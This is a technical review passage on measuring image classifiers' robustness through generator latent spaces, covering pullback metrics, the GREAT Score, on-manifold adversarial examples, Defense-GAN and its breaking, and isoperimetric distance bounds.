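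Take a two-dimensional latent space and rotate every vector around the origin by an angle that depends only on its length r. The standard normal distribution has the same density at all points of a given length, so rotating each circle by its own angle leaves the distribution unchanged. Call the rotation g, and define a new generator that first undoes it and then applies the old one:

G′(z) = G(g⁻¹(z))

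G′ produces the same images as G with the same probabilities, so the training loss cannot favour one over the other. Hauberg makes this argument for variational autoencoders, and it also applies to the GANs that Zhao and colleagues used, because a GAN's critic receives only the outputs. Their inverter's loss doesn't favour G or G′ either, since rotating the results of an exact inverter for G by g gives an exact inverter for G′.

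The rotation changes the distances between points. If a point at distance r from the origin turns by an angle of π(r − 1), then (1, 0) stays where it is and (2, 0) turns by half a circle to (−2, 0). The two points were 1 apart and are now 3 apart, although they still generate the same two images. Hauberg concludes that distances in such a latent space are "effectively arbitrary".

The rotation can also reverse the ranking of two classifiers without changing either one's prediction for any image. Suppose the search starts at (1, 0), only images from a tiny region around (2, 0) fool classifier A, and only images from a tiny region around (−1, 0) fool classifier B. The latent distance is about 1 for A and 2 for B, so B looks more robust. The rotation moves A's fooling region to (−2, 0) and leaves B's around (−1, 0). The distance is now about 3 for A and still about 2 for B, so A looks more robust.

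Zhao and colleagues used one generator for both classifiers, which makes the comparison well defined, but the ranking can still depend on the generator. Hauberg's rotation is an extreme case and doesn't show how much distances vary between training runs of the same generator.

### Measuring along the data manifold

One remedy is to measure a latent step by how much it changes the output. Arvanitidis, Hansen and Hauberg (2017), in *Latent Space Oddity*, point out that latent distances have no physical units and depend on details of the networks. They use the generator's Jacobian J instead. A very short latent step δ changes the output by about Jδ, and the squared length of that change is

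‖Jδ‖² = δᵀ(JᵀJ)δ

The matrix M(z) = J(z)ᵀJ(z) is the pullback metric, so called because it pulls the distance measure of output space back into latent space. It varies from point to point, so the length of a longer latent path γ(t) is an integral over its short steps:

length(γ) = ∫ √( γ′(t)ᵀ M(γ(t)) γ′(t) ) dt

The distance between two latent vectors is the length of the shortest path between them. This path, called a geodesic, need not be a straight line in latent space.

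On the circle, the generator G(z) = (cos z, sin z) has JᵀJ = 1, and the pullback distance from the lowest point to the horizontal axis is π/2 ≈ 1.57. The rescaled generator (cos 2πz, sin 2πz) has JᵀJ = 4π², so each unit of latent length corresponds to 2π units of pullback length. The latent step shrinks to 0.25, but the pullback distance is still 0.25 × 2π ≈ 1.57. In Hauberg's rotation, each old path becomes a curved path that generates the same sequence of images, so its pullback length stays the same.

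Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025) proved in *Identifying Metric Structures of Deep Latent Variable Models* that if two generators give the same data distribution and meet certain conditions, the pullback distance between any two outputs is the same under both. The conditions include that no two latent vectors generate the same output and that both generators produce the same set of outputs. Straight-line latent distance is also the same under both generators only if the surface they produce is flat (has zero curvature).

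They also measured how much distances change with retraining. They trained 30 models from different random starts and calculated the distances between the same 100 pairs of test images in each model. For each pair, they divided the standard deviation of the 30 distances by their mean. This ratio was lower on average for pullback distances than for straight-line distances, both on a set of three handwritten digits and on photographs of celebrities.

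Their significance test used the result they hoped to support as the null hypothesis, so the reported p-value of 1.00 means only that the data don't contradict that result. But the test statistics, −8.64 for digits and −22.33 for faces, are negative enough that a test in the usual direction would also support pullback distances.

Pullback distances also match digit classes better than straight-line distances do. Arvanitidis and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder on three digits at a time, grouped the latent vectors by k-means clustering without labels, and scored how well the clusters matched the true digits. The score rose from 78% with straight-line distances to 94% with pullback distances for the digits 0, 1 and 2, from 78% to 90% for 3, 4 and 7, and from 65% to 81% for 5, 6 and 9. They didn't use the distance to compare classifiers, so they didn't test whether it measures robustness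 either.

For some generators, a straight line in latent space may be a reasonable approximation of the shortest path, or geodesic. *The Riemannian Geometry of Deep Generative Models* (2017) found that variational autoencoders trained on celebrity faces and house numbers produced surfaces with surprisingly little curvature, so straight latent lines were close to geodesics. The paper's stated caveat is that the experiments covered only one type of network and two datasets. Syrota and colleagues also found that straight lines and geodesics gave very similar sequences of faces, but the straight-line distances varied more between training runs than the geodesic distances did. Even when a straight line is the shortest path, its latent length doesn't measure how much the image changes along it.

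### What the pullback metric costs

The original search compares candidates by subtracting vectors and taking a norm, which takes almost no computation. With the pullback metric, each comparison requires computing a shortest path. Arvanitidis and colleagues found these paths by numerically solving a system of differential equations, while Syrota and colleagues fitted a smooth curve between the two points by repeated optimisation. Each round of Zhao and colleagues' simpler search produces 5,000 candidates with their image settings.

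A tester could save time by running the search with straight-line distances and calculating the pullback distance only for the final result. But the fooling point closest in a straight line may not be the closest along the surface, in which case the upper bound would be looser.

The method also needs derivatives of the generator, although it still treats the classifier as a black box. The networks must be smooth enough for the path equations to make sense, which Arvanitidis and colleagues ensure by using suitable activation functions. Zhao and colleagues' sentence generator doesn't meet these requirements, for the same reason that gradient search fails on it.

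Distances can also be misleading in parts of latent space far from any training data. If a generator's output barely changes there, the pullback metric is close to zero, and even a path that is long in latent coordinates has almost no length under the metric. Hauberg calls such regions "teleports". In his example, the data lie on a circle, but the shortest paths leave it and cross the empty region. A search that uses these paths could measure a distant fooling point as close.

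Arvanitidis and colleagues address this by including the generator's uncertainty. Their generator outputs a mean μ(z) and a standard deviation σ(z) for every pixel, and the expected metric becomes

M = J_μᵀJ_μ + J_σᵀJ_σ

where J_μ and J_σ are the Jacobians of the two functions. If uncertainty rises steeply away from the data, the second term makes paths through those regions long. But ordinary networks estimate uncertainty poorly where they have no training data, so Arvanitidis and colleagues added a special network whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data. Syrota and colleagues trained an ensemble of eight decoders for the same purpose. The GANs that Zhao and colleagues used for images output a single image for each latent vector and give no uncertainty at all.

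The tester must also choose how to measure distance in output space. Arvanitidis and colleagues add up squared pixel changes, which brings back the measure latent-space search was meant to avoid. Syrota and colleagues reply that the pullback metric applies pixel distance only to tiny steps along the surface and never cuts across regions without realistic images. This avoids the impossible shortcut through the centre of the circle, but slightly rotating a finely striped image still counts as a large change.

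### GREAT Score: averaging confidence instead of searching

A generator can also help test robustness without any search in latent space. Li, Chen and Ho (2023), in *GREAT Score*, use one only to supply labelled test images. They ask a conditional generator for an image of class c and query the classifier once. If f_k is the classifier's confidence in class k, between 0 and 1, the image scores

g = √(π/2) · max(0, f_c − max f_k over all k ≠ c)

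A wrong prediction scores 0, and a correct one scores up to about 1.25, with a higher score the more its confidence exceeds the runner-up's. The GREAT Score is the average of these scores over many generated images, usually 500 in the experiments. The classifier that answers "7" to every digit with full confidence would score about 0.125, since it is right on a tenth of the images. The score penalises inaccuracy directly, but it relies on the generator to produce the class requested.

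Each generated image has a smallest pixel change, measured as Euclidean distance, that makes the classifier wrong. Li and colleagues claim in their first theorem that the average of these smallest changes is never less than the GREAT Score. If this were true, one query per image would certify robustness against every attack of that kind.

The theorem can't hold as stated. A softmax function turns a classifier's raw scores into probabilities. Dividing the scores by a small number first, called the temperature, makes the probabilities more extreme but doesn't change the predicted class, so the smallest perturbation that fools the classifier on each image stays the same. But as the temperature falls, the GREAT Score rises towards 1.25 for every correctly classified image. A classifier that is right on 95% of the images could therefore score almost 1.19 even if a pixel change of size 0.1 fooled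 it on every image.

The error is in the step from latent vectors to pixels. The proof uses a lemma that limits how quickly a function's average over normally distributed noise can change when the noise shifts. Here the noise is the latent vector, but Li and colleagues apply the lemma to a shift δ added to the generated image. Their calculation also adds the same δ to every image, while an attacker can choose a different one for each. The lemma does show that moving every latent vector by the same step cannot reduce the average of max(0, f_c − max f_k) to zero unless the step is at least as long as the GREAT Score.

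Li and colleagues' experiments don't expose the problem because they left out the kind of model that would break the bound, one with confident predictions and no robustness. They tested 17 classifiers of CIFAR-10 images from RobustBench, a public ranking of models by robust accuracy (the share of images that a model still classifies correctly under attack), and included only models with robust accuracy above zero. For every model tested, the score was lower than the average pixel change found by the Carlini–Wagner attack, an optimisation method that looks for small perturbations.

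A score without a valid guarantee can still rank models usefully. RobustBench ranks models with AutoAttack, a standard combination of several strong attacks. Li and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones, to compare this ranking with their own. They also ran AutoAttack on generated images. The results depend heavily on how they converted raw scores into confidences.

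| Conversion to confidences | Correlation with RobustBench | Correlation with AutoAttack on generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, no tuning | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| Sigmoid, tuned | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| Softmax, tuned | −0.50 | −0.53 |
| Softmax then sigmoid, tuned | −0.25 | −0.27 |
| Sigmoid then softmax, tuned | 0.90 | 0.69 |

A sigmoid maps each raw score separately to a number between 0 and 1, while softmax makes the class probabilities add up to 1. For the tuned versions, Li and colleagues chose the temperature that best matched the models' order under the Carlini–Wagner attack. Of four conversions, they then adopted sigmoid followed by softmax because it gave the best result. The correlation of 0.90 reflects both choices, and the tuning used attack results for the same models, so the untuned 0.66 is a fairer estimate of what the score can do without an attack. In the untuned ranking, the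 model with the highest GREAT Score was only seventh on RobustBench.

On five ImageNet models, Li and colleagues' scores had a rank correlation of 0.8 with RobustBench's ranking. (They also give it as 0.9 in one place, but the scores they list yield 0.8.) RobustBench had no Euclidean ranking for ImageNet, so they used its ranking for attacks that limit the change to each pixel, which their theorem doesn't cover.

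Li and colleagues report that the untuned score is 800 to 2,000 times faster to compute than AutoAttack, but the times per image that they list for the 17 models imply a speedup of roughly 450 to 1,800 times. Tuning removes much of this advantage because it requires an attack on each generated image.

Their second theorem gives a number of images sufficient for a reliable average, but the bound is very loose. For 500 images, it guarantees with 95% confidence only that the sample average is within about 0.8 of the true one, on a scale that ends at 1.25. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result for averages of bounded numbers, gives about 0.08 for the same sample.

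Li and colleagues also used the score to compare groups of inputs within one classifier. They generated 500 faces for each of four groups and sent them to six online services that classify gender. All six services scored lower on faces with glasses than on faces without. They checked this for one service, DeepFace, with a black-box pixel attack. Under attack, DeepFace correctly classified 65.8% of the faces with glasses and 89.0% of those without. This is better evidence than the 2017 latent distances because it compares the score with the result of an attack.

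### Counterfactual distance

Researchers also use a similar search to explain a classifier's predictions. They look for a counterfactual explanation, which is a small, meaningful change to an input that alters the prediction, such as a change to a face that makes the classifier label it old. *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* (2026) argues that distance to the decision boundary is not enough to predict how such a search will behave. A nearby boundary may lead into a region with few examples of the target class, where a counterfactual is of little use. The paper therefore combines an estimate of boundary distance with a measure of how well data from the target class cover the surrounding area.

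To estimate the boundary, the paper treats the classifier as approximately linear around the input and uses the scores of the top two classes. It proposes that the two quantities together account for differences between models with similar predictive performance. Zhao and colleagues' experiments lack this kind of comparison, since their classifiers with longer distances were also more accurate. But the paper measures distances in the embedding space of a pretrained encoder, a network that turns inputs into vectors, so they depend on the encoder much as latent distances depend on a generator.

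*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) warns that measuring output changes in pixels can make a path look efficient even when it exploits directions to which a classifier is adversarially sensitive. It therefore checks counterfactuals in the feature space of a separate robust network, where adversarial perturbations change distances less. Such a feature space could replace pixel space in a pullback metric, but the resulting robustness score would depend on the choice of robust network as well as the generator.

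### When two distances are comparable

Latent distances can rank two classifiers only if both searches use the same generator. The average distances of 1.24 for the random forest on digits and 0.26 for TreeLSTM on sentences come from different latent spaces, so they cannot be compared. Distances from two generators trained on the same images cannot be compared either, even if the generators' outputs look equally good.

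Both searches also need the same inverter, because it sets the starting point. If one inverter places an image closer to the decision boundary than another does, this will look like a difference in robustness. The tester should check for reconstructions that already change a classifier's prediction, since the inverter may then have caused a distance of zero.

Testers should compare two classifiers on the same inputs, because some digits are ambiguous and close to a change of class for any sensible classifier. Comparing distances input by input removes much of the variation between digits. Zhao and colleagues did this by reporting the share of inputs on which each classifier had the largest distance. To compare robustness separately from accuracy, testers should keep only the inputs that both classifiers label correctly.

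A search with more samples has more chances to find a close fooling point, so it tends to give a shorter distance for the same classifier. Comparisons between classifiers should therefore use the same number of samples, shell width, stopping rule and treatment of searches that find nothing. If the tester leaves failed searches out of the average, a classifier that the search fails to fool on many inputs can look less robust than it is.

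Even under these conditions, the ranking holds only for the chosen generator. To check how much the ranking depends on the generator, a tester can retrain the generator and inverter from several random starts and repeat the comparison on the same inputs, much as Syrota and colleagues did with their 30 models. If the order of the classifiers changes between runs, their latent distances do not support a ranking.

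## How do latent-space searches relate to small pixel perturbations?

A small pixel perturbation usually moves an image off the data manifold, while a latent-space search stays among the images its generator can produce. Resistance to one attack poorly predicts resistance to the other. Classifiers that withstand pixel perturbations still fail on realistic generated images, and training on generated images alone leaves a classifier vulnerable to pixel perturbations. The two kinds of resistance also relate differently to accuracy, as more training data makes a classifier harder to fool on the manifold but barely changes how easily pixel perturbations fool it.

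### Testing on a manifold that is known exactly

Most of this evidence comes from Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*. They define an on-manifold adversarial example through the true data distribution p. For an input x of class y, it is a changed version x̃ with

f(x̃) ≠ y, and p(y | x̃) > p(y′ | x̃) for every other class y′

The first condition requires the classifier to be wrong. The second is label preservation, which Zhao and colleagues' search does not enforce.

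Nobody knows p for real photographs, so Stutz and colleagues built FONTS, a dataset in which they control how each image is made. It contains the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts. A program shifts, shears, scales and rotates each letter at random and draws it at 28 by 28 pixels. This program is a perfect generator whose latent variables are the letter, the font and six transformation parameters. It is also differentiable, so a search can use its gradients.

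They also used three sets of real images: handwritten digits from EMNIST, small greyscale pictures of clothes from Fashion-MNIST, and celebrity faces from CelebA, which the classifier sorted into male and female. They had to learn the manifold for these images, so they trained a separate VAE-GAN (a variational autoencoder whose decoder must also fool a discriminator) for each class. A generator trained only on 5s should still produce a 5 after a moderate step in latent space.

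The attack encodes x as z and looks for the latent step ζ that raises the classifier's loss most:

max L(f(G(z + ζ)), y), subject to |ζᵢ| ≤ 0.3 for every coordinate i

The latent search follows the gradient for up to 40 steps from each of five random starts. Both it and the pixel attack in the same experiments have a limit of 0.3, but the pixel attack's limit applies to each pixel, so the two limits aren't comparable. Stutz and colleagues report a success rate, which is the share of correctly classified test images from which the search reaches an image that fools the classifier. This rate measures whether the search succeeds within the latent limit, rather than the latent distance to the fooling image.

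To vary test error without changing the architecture, they trained small convolutional networks on anything from 250 to 40,000 images.

### Pixel perturbations leave the manifold

For each pixel-space adversarial example in FONTS, Stutz and colleagues searched for the nearest image that the program could have drawn with the same letter and font. This was almost always the original test image, so the example's distance from the manifold was about the full length of the perturbation. This means the perturbation left the manifold at nearly a right angle. On EMNIST, they approximated the manifold near each image by its 50 nearest neighbours and got a similar result, while the on-manifold examples lay much closer to the manifold.

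Their explanation is that a well-trained classifier has near-zero loss on all realistic images. The loss then hardly changes along the manifold, so its gradient has to point away from the manifold. This can only be approximately true, because if the loss were exactly constant around x, there would be no on-manifold adversarial examples there.

The right angle confirms that pixel attacks leave the FONTS manifold, but it is weak evidence that they are biased toward leaving it, because a random direction would make nearly the same angle. With the letter and font fixed, the manifold has six dimensions in a space of 784. A random direction therefore has an expected share of only 6/784 of its squared length along the manifold, which corresponds to an angle of about 85 degrees.

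Some later defences are designed around this departure. *Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment* (2026) penalises adversarial examples for drifting away from their class. It measures the drift in the classifier's feature space, using a small generator for each class. The generators produce features instead of images because features are easier to model when a class has few examples.

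### On-manifold failures follow test error

Stutz and colleagues found on-manifold adversarial examples much harder to obtain than pixel-space ones. Changes such as removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover usually alter the pixels more than a pixel attack does. This is one reason an attack that minimises pixel change rarely finds on-manifold examples.

The on-manifold success rate fell as the number of training images rose and test error fell. The relationship was clearest on FONTS and EMNIST. It also held for other architectures and attacks, including a transfer attack, which builds its examples on one network and uses them against another. The success rate excludes test images that the classifier already gets wrong, so it doesn't simply count the same mistakes as test error.

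The success rate of pixel attacks barely changed with test error, except for networks that had undergone adversarial training. This may partly be a ceiling effect. For one type of network, the rate stayed near 100% at every training size, so it couldn't reveal a relationship with test error. On CelebA, however, Stutz and colleagues also measured the average size of the perturbation, which has no such ceiling, and reached the same conclusion.

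The results were weaker where the generators were worse. On Fashion-MNIST, on-manifold success was less closely related to test error, which Stutz and colleagues attribute to generated images that were not close enough to the classifier's real mistakes. On CelebA, most on-manifold examples did not look very realistic, but on-manifold success still fell with test error.

If on-manifold examples resemble ordinary mistakes, training on them should improve accuracy. It did on FONTS, most of all when training images were scarce. The gain was smaller on EMNIST and faded on Fashion-MNIST. Stutz and colleagues recovered it there by replacing the generator with a search over shifts, rotations and other transformations known to preserve the class. They also tried one generator for all classes, with a tighter limit of 0.1, but too many of its images crossed into another class, and training on them slightly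 reduced accuracy.

These findings bear on a claim by Tsipras and colleagues that on some datasets, no classifier can be both accurate and robust. In a two-feature version of their example, the first feature matches the label (1 or −1) with probability 0.9, and the second is normally distributed around 3 for one class and −3 for the other. The attacker may shift the second feature by 6, so an input from one class becomes a typical member of the other. Stutz and colleagues object that the shifted input isn't an adversarial example because the correct answer has changed, but they acknowledge that this objection depends on their definition.

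They still found that adversarial training on pixel noise lowers accuracy, which they attribute to the network having to learn noise patterns as well as the task itself. On FONTS, adversarial training matched the accuracy of normal training when it had 1.5 to 2 times as much data.

### Realistic images against classifiers built for pixel noise

In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018) tested whether defences against pixel noise also work against generated images. Their search uses a conditional GAN instead of starting from a photograph. This GAN, an AC-GAN, generates an image g(z, y) from a latent vector z and a class y. Training it also produces an auxiliary classifier c that predicts the class of an image.

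To make the target classifier f mistake an image of class s for class t, the search draws a random latent vector z⁰ and follows the gradient to minimise three terms:

−log f(t | g(z, s)) + λ₁ · (1/m) Σ max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − ε, 0) − λ₂ · log c(s | g(z, s))

The first term makes f more confident in the wrong class t. The second penalises any of the m latent coordinates that moves more than ε from its starting value. Without this penalty, every search for a class might end at the same image, so it is there to add variety and is not meant to find the nearest fooling point. The third term keeps the auxiliary classifier c confident in s, on the assumption that c and f tend to make different mistakes. A second version of the search can also add a small amount of pixel noise to the generated image.

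Song and colleagues then had people label the images, because the loss doesn't guarantee that each one shows the intended class. They asked five workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to choose a class for each image or reject it, and took the majority vote. On ordinary digits, 99.6% of the majority votes matched the true label.

Song and colleagues first attacked two digit classifiers with certified defences, which prove for a given image that no change of up to 0.1 per pixel can alter the prediction. Kolter and Wong's defence limits the success rate of such changes to 5.8%, and a weaker one by Raghunathan and colleagues limits it to 35.0%. Song and colleagues report that their own attack succeeded 88.8% of the time against the first and 86.6% against the second. The certificates remain valid because they don't cover images far from any test image.

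The next targets had been adversarially trained. For each pair of classes, Song and colleagues produced 100 images that the target assigned to the chosen wrong class. The table compares the results with those of a pixel attack.

| Classifier | Accuracy on ordinary images | Pixel attack succeeds | Generated images succeed | Generated images plus noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues' network, handwritten digits | 98.4% | 10.4% | 85.2% | 85.0% |
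| Residual network, house numbers | 96.3% | 59.9% | 84.2% | 91.6% |
| Residual network, male or female faces | 97.3% | 20.5% | 91.1% | 86.7% |

The success rates in this table have different denominators. The pixel attack starts from existing images and fails on many of them. In the certified-defence experiment, Song and colleagues state that every generated image fooled the classifier by design, and that their rate is the share of these images that people assigned to the intended class. The targeted rates also come from labelling finished examples. A rate of 85% therefore measures how well the generator kept to the intended class, and a classifier that very rarely fails could have the same rate as one that often does. For the digit 1, the share was only 48.3% against one certified defence and 57.3% against the other. The experiment does establish that thousands of recognisable images fool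 classifiers with strong defences against pixel noise.

The generated images were also harder to spot than heavy pixel noise. Song and colleagues raised the limit on a pixel attack until it succeeded about as often as their own attack against the certified defences, then asked people to pick out the altered image from a pair. For one defence, people were right 92.9% of the time with pixel noise and 76.8% with generated images. For the other, the figures were 87.6% and 78.2%. Guessing would give 50%, so people could often detect both kinds.

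Most of these images did not fool other classifiers. Song and colleagues took the images that fooled Mądry and colleagues' network and that people had confirmed as valid, and tested them on a copy of the network without adversarial training. This copy classified 95.1% of them correctly, compared with 99.5% of ordinary digits. The certified defences did worse, at 77.1% and 84.3%. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) argues that optimising in the latent space of a pretrained generator naturally helps attacks transfer between architectures, but the results on digits suggest that using a latent space isn't enough to ensure this.

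### Projection onto the generator as a defence

If pixel noise pushes an image off the manifold, a defender might move it back before classifying it. This is the idea of Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*. For an incoming image x, the defence looks for the latent vector whose output is closest:

z* = argmin ‖G(z) − x‖²

It then classifies G(z*) in place of x. In the main experiments, it takes 200 gradient steps from each of ten random starts and keeps the best result. More steps are not always better, because a long search begins to reproduce the adversarial noise.

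Without the defence, the fast gradient sign method cut the accuracy of one digit classifier from 99.7% to 21.7%. With the defence, accuracy was 98.8% under the same attack and 98.9% under the stronger Carlini–Wagner attack. Samangouei and colleagues argue that a gradient attack would struggle because it has to differentiate through all 200 steps of the projection.

Fawzi and colleagues proved that if each input is first projected exactly onto the generator's outputs, a classifier's robustness to arbitrary pixel changes is at least half its in-distribution robustness. But this protects only a classifier that is already robust on those outputs.

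In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found digits G(z) that looked like a given test image but changed the classifier's prediction. An exact projection onto the generator's outputs would return such an image unchanged, so it would offer no protection. Defense-GAN's projection is inexact, and its errors happened to undo many of these attacks. Athalye and colleagues therefore built a second attack that replaces the gradient of the projection with a simpler approximation, and it succeeded 45% of the time.

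Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, completed the break. Suppose that a real image x and its altered copy x′ are at most ε apart, and that each is within η of the image that replaces it after projection, G(z) or G(z′). By the triangle inequality, G(z) and G(z′) are at most 2η + ε apart. The worst an attacker can do therefore has an upper bound, which comes from a search over pairs of latent vectors:

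max L(f(G(z)), f(G(z′))) over z and z′, subject to ‖G(z) − G(z′)‖ ≤ 2η + ε

Here L measures how much the two predictions differ. Jalal and colleagues call this the overpowered attack, because the attacker chooses both images and can exploit any error in the projection.

Neither image in such a pair has to be near a real one, so the search had to be changed to attack Defense-GAN on the test set. The new search fixed a test image x and varied a single vector z, keeping its image G(z) within a pixel budget of x. It also averaged the loss over random noise added to G(z), so that the image would still fool the classifier if the projection returned something slightly different. Defense-GAN's accuracy fell to 3% with the settings that Athalye and colleagues had used, and to 5% with the original ones. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) also describes the defence as broken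 by this search.

As Jalal and colleagues write the pixel budget, the Euclidean distance divided by 784 may not exceed 0.0051. This allows a total change of 4.0, which is generous compared with the 1.5 and 2.5 in their other tests on digits. Still, the attack shows that the two kinds of adversarial example overlap, since an output of the generator can also lie within a pixel budget of a test image.

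Jalal and colleagues then trained a digit classifier to resist the pair search. The classifier had already undergone Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training. In each round, they took one training step to make its predictions more similar within each of 50 latent pairs, then returned to pixel-based training for five passes through the data. About ten rounds raised accuracy under a pixel attack of Euclidean size 1.5 from 89.9% to 96.3%. TRADES, a form of adversarial training that balances accuracy against robustness, reached 91.9%.

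With a larger attack of size 2.5, the new classifier still got 95.2% right, while the starting classifier fell to 76.1% and TRADES to 69.6%. It is surprising that the new classifier lost only one point under an attack well beyond the size used in training. It may really be robust, or projected gradient descent, the only attack in this comparison, may have got stuck, a failure Athalye and colleagues had documented for other defences. Testing with attacks that don't rely on gradients would help decide between these explanations.

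### Training on both kinds of example

Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020), in *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, found that latent training helped against pixel attacks only when combined with pixel training. They tested each kind of training separately and then together, on richer images than digits. They trained StyleGAN, a generator of detailed images, on 69,480 ImageNet photographs in ten broad classes, then replaced every photograph with the closest image the generator could produce. The resulting dataset, OM-ImageNet, lies exactly on the generator's surface, so reconstruction error can't affect the comparison.

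They trained 50-layer residual networks against pixel changes of up to 4/255, latent changes of up to 0.02 per coordinate, or both. The combined method sums the classifier's worst losses under the two kinds of change. The table gives the share of 7,200 test images that each network classified correctly.

| Training | No attack | Pixel attack | Latent attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.7% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
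| Pixel examples | 73.3% | 38.9% | 7.2% |
| Latent examples, one gradient step | 80.8% | 0.0% | 20.2% |
| Latent examples, five gradient steps | 78.1% | 0.3% | 27.5% |
| Both | 78.0% | 37.9% | 20.5% |

Latent training gave almost no protection against pixel noise. Pixel training protected slightly against latent changes, but far less than latent training did. The combined method kept nearly all of the pixel robustness and was more accurate on unaltered images than pixel training alone, but it scored seven points lower than the best latent-trained network under the latent attack.

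The combined network also coped better with attacks that neither method had prepared it for. With adversarial fog, accuracy was 31.8%, compared with 19.8% after pixel training alone, and with adversarial snow it was 51.2% compared with 46.4%. On the original photographs, which the generator can't reproduce exactly, the combined network scored 74.7% without an attack and 34.6% under the pixel attack. Pixel training alone gave 71.1% and 37.3%. (One column of the results on photographs, for an attack that limits the total pixel change, matches the column for generated images to the second decimal for all four defended networks, which suggests a copying error.)

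Lin and colleagues assumed that a latent change of 0.02 does not change an image's class. They used one generator for all ten classes, which had caused problems for Stutz and colleagues, and did not have people check the labels. If some images did change class, the accuracies under latent attack are too low, and the networks trained on some wrong labels. The gain in ordinary accuracy suggests that such cases were not common enough to outweigh the benefit of the training.

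*Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection* (2025) attacks a detector of AI-generated images, built on the large pretrained image-and-text model CLIP, by changing the latent vector from which an image generator starts. Adversarial training on the resulting images improved the detector's generalisation considerably more than training on any of three kinds of pixel attack, although those also helped. Label preservation isn't a problem in this task, because every image the generator produces is AI-generated. The result therefore doesn't show whether latent training would help as much when a classifier has to tell dogs from cats.

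### Security flaw or ordinary test error?

Stutz et al. and Song et al. draw different conclusions from failures on realistic images. Stutz et al. treat an on-manifold adversarial example as a generalisation error, because it has a non-zero probability under the data distribution and a large enough test set would eventually contain something like it. On this view, the usual remedy of more data and better training applies, and robustness on the manifold needs no separate theory.

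Song and colleagues argue that any input that fools a classifier without confusing people is a potential security threat. In their example, an attacker who wants to mislead a self-driving car can make a new stop sign with a different font or size instead of putting stickers on an existing one. A defence that covers only small changes to existing signs would not cover this attack.

An error rate low enough for sorting post may barely hinder an attacker, because test error is an average and an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random. Mądry and colleagues' digit network is 98.4% accurate, so even random test digits would produce an error about once in 60 attempts, and an attacker with unlimited attempts can keep trying until one does. Song and colleagues' search gives the attacker more control, letting them choose both the digit people see and the digit the classifier outputs.

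The claim that on-manifold robustness is "essentially generalization" is also stronger than the evidence supports. Test error is the share of realistic inputs that a classifier gets wrong, while the on-manifold success rate is the share of correctly classified inputs that have a misclassified one nearby. Two classifiers that each mislabel 1% of realistic images can therefore have different success rates. Few searches will reach the errors if they all lie in one compact region of latent space, but a search from almost any image may find one if they are scattered in thousands of tiny pockets.

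In Lin and colleagues' results, the more accurate network was not always more robust to latent attacks. Their network with one-step latent training was more accurate than the one with five-step training (80.8% against 78.1%), but less robust to the latent attack (20.2% against 27.5%). The ordinary network was also more accurate than the pixel-trained one but less robust on the manifold. Stutz and colleagues' finding is strongest when the architecture and training method are fixed and the amount of data varies, whereas these comparisons change the training method.

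*On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) studies attacks on linear classifiers in which the altered input must keep its true label. The error under attack approaches the ordinary test error as the permitted change shrinks to zero, and approaches 100% as the permitted change grows without limit. An imperfect classifier with a low test error can therefore still fail on nearly every input if the permitted change is large enough.

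The undefended copy of Mądry and colleagues' network classified 95.1% of the failures correctly, so they are not merely digits that any classifier would find hard. Its 4.9% error rate on them was still about ten times its usual 0.5%, so the images were somewhat harder than average. Song and colleagues attribute such failures to covariate shift, meaning that test inputs follow a different distribution from the training data. An attacker who searches a generator's latent space creates such a shift by selecting images that would rarely occur by chance. Collecting more ordinary training data may reduce these failures, as it did for Stutz and colleagues, but a low average error does not guarantee that few inputs have a failure nearby.

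## How large can the distance be for any classifier?

If a generator's latent vectors follow a normal distribution, the typical latent distance to a change of prediction has an upper limit unless the classifier gives the same answer most of the time. Fawzi and colleagues proved this without assuming anything about how the classifier works. For a classifier that predicts ten classes equally often, at least half of all latent vectors lie within about 0.36 of a change of prediction. The same limit applies to a classifier that never errs, so a short latent distance alone does not show an error. A later bound covers only the distance to an error and permits much longer distances.

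### The isoperimetric inequality

Among all shapes of a given volume, a ball has the smallest surface. Similarly, if we measure regions of latent space by their probability under a normal distribution instead of their volume, the region with the smallest boundary for a given probability is a half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary). A half-space also gains the least probability when it expands by a fixed distance in every direction.

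Let Φ(t) be the probability that a standard normal number falls below t. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, if a set A of latent vectors has probability Φ(a), then the set of all vectors within distance η of A has probability at least Φ(a + η).

To apply this to a classifier, take all latent vectors whose outputs receive prediction i, and call their probability pᵢ. The vectors with any other prediction have probability 1 − pᵢ, which equals Φ(aᵢ) for some number aᵢ. Now expand this outside set by η. It spreads into class i and covers a strip along the border, made up of the vectors of class i that are within η of a different prediction. By the inequality, the strip has probability at least Φ(aᵢ + η) − Φ(aᵢ). Strips in different classes don't overlap, so their probabilities add up. If r is the true latent distance, the shortest step that changes the prediction, then

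P(r ≤ η) ≥ Σ [Φ(aᵢ + η) − Φ(aᵢ)], summed over all classes i

Fawzi and colleagues prove the theorem for distances between images, and that proof requires a smooth generator. They note that the version for distances in latent space doesn't require smoothness, because its proof uses only the way the classifier divides up that space. This version therefore holds even for a sentence generator whose output jumps from one word to another.

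### The ceiling in numbers

With two equally likely predictions, aᵢ is 0 and the right-hand side is 2Φ(η) − 1. This reaches one half at η ≈ 0.67, so the median distance can't be larger. With ten, aᵢ ≈ 1.28, and the sum reaches one half where Φ(1.28 + η) = 0.95, at η ≈ 0.36. The mean has a ceiling too:

E[r] ≤ Σ [φ(aᵢ) − aᵢpᵢ], where φ is the standard normal density

The values in the table are calculated from these two formulas. Fawzi and colleagues do not print them, but a reader can check them with a table of the normal distribution.

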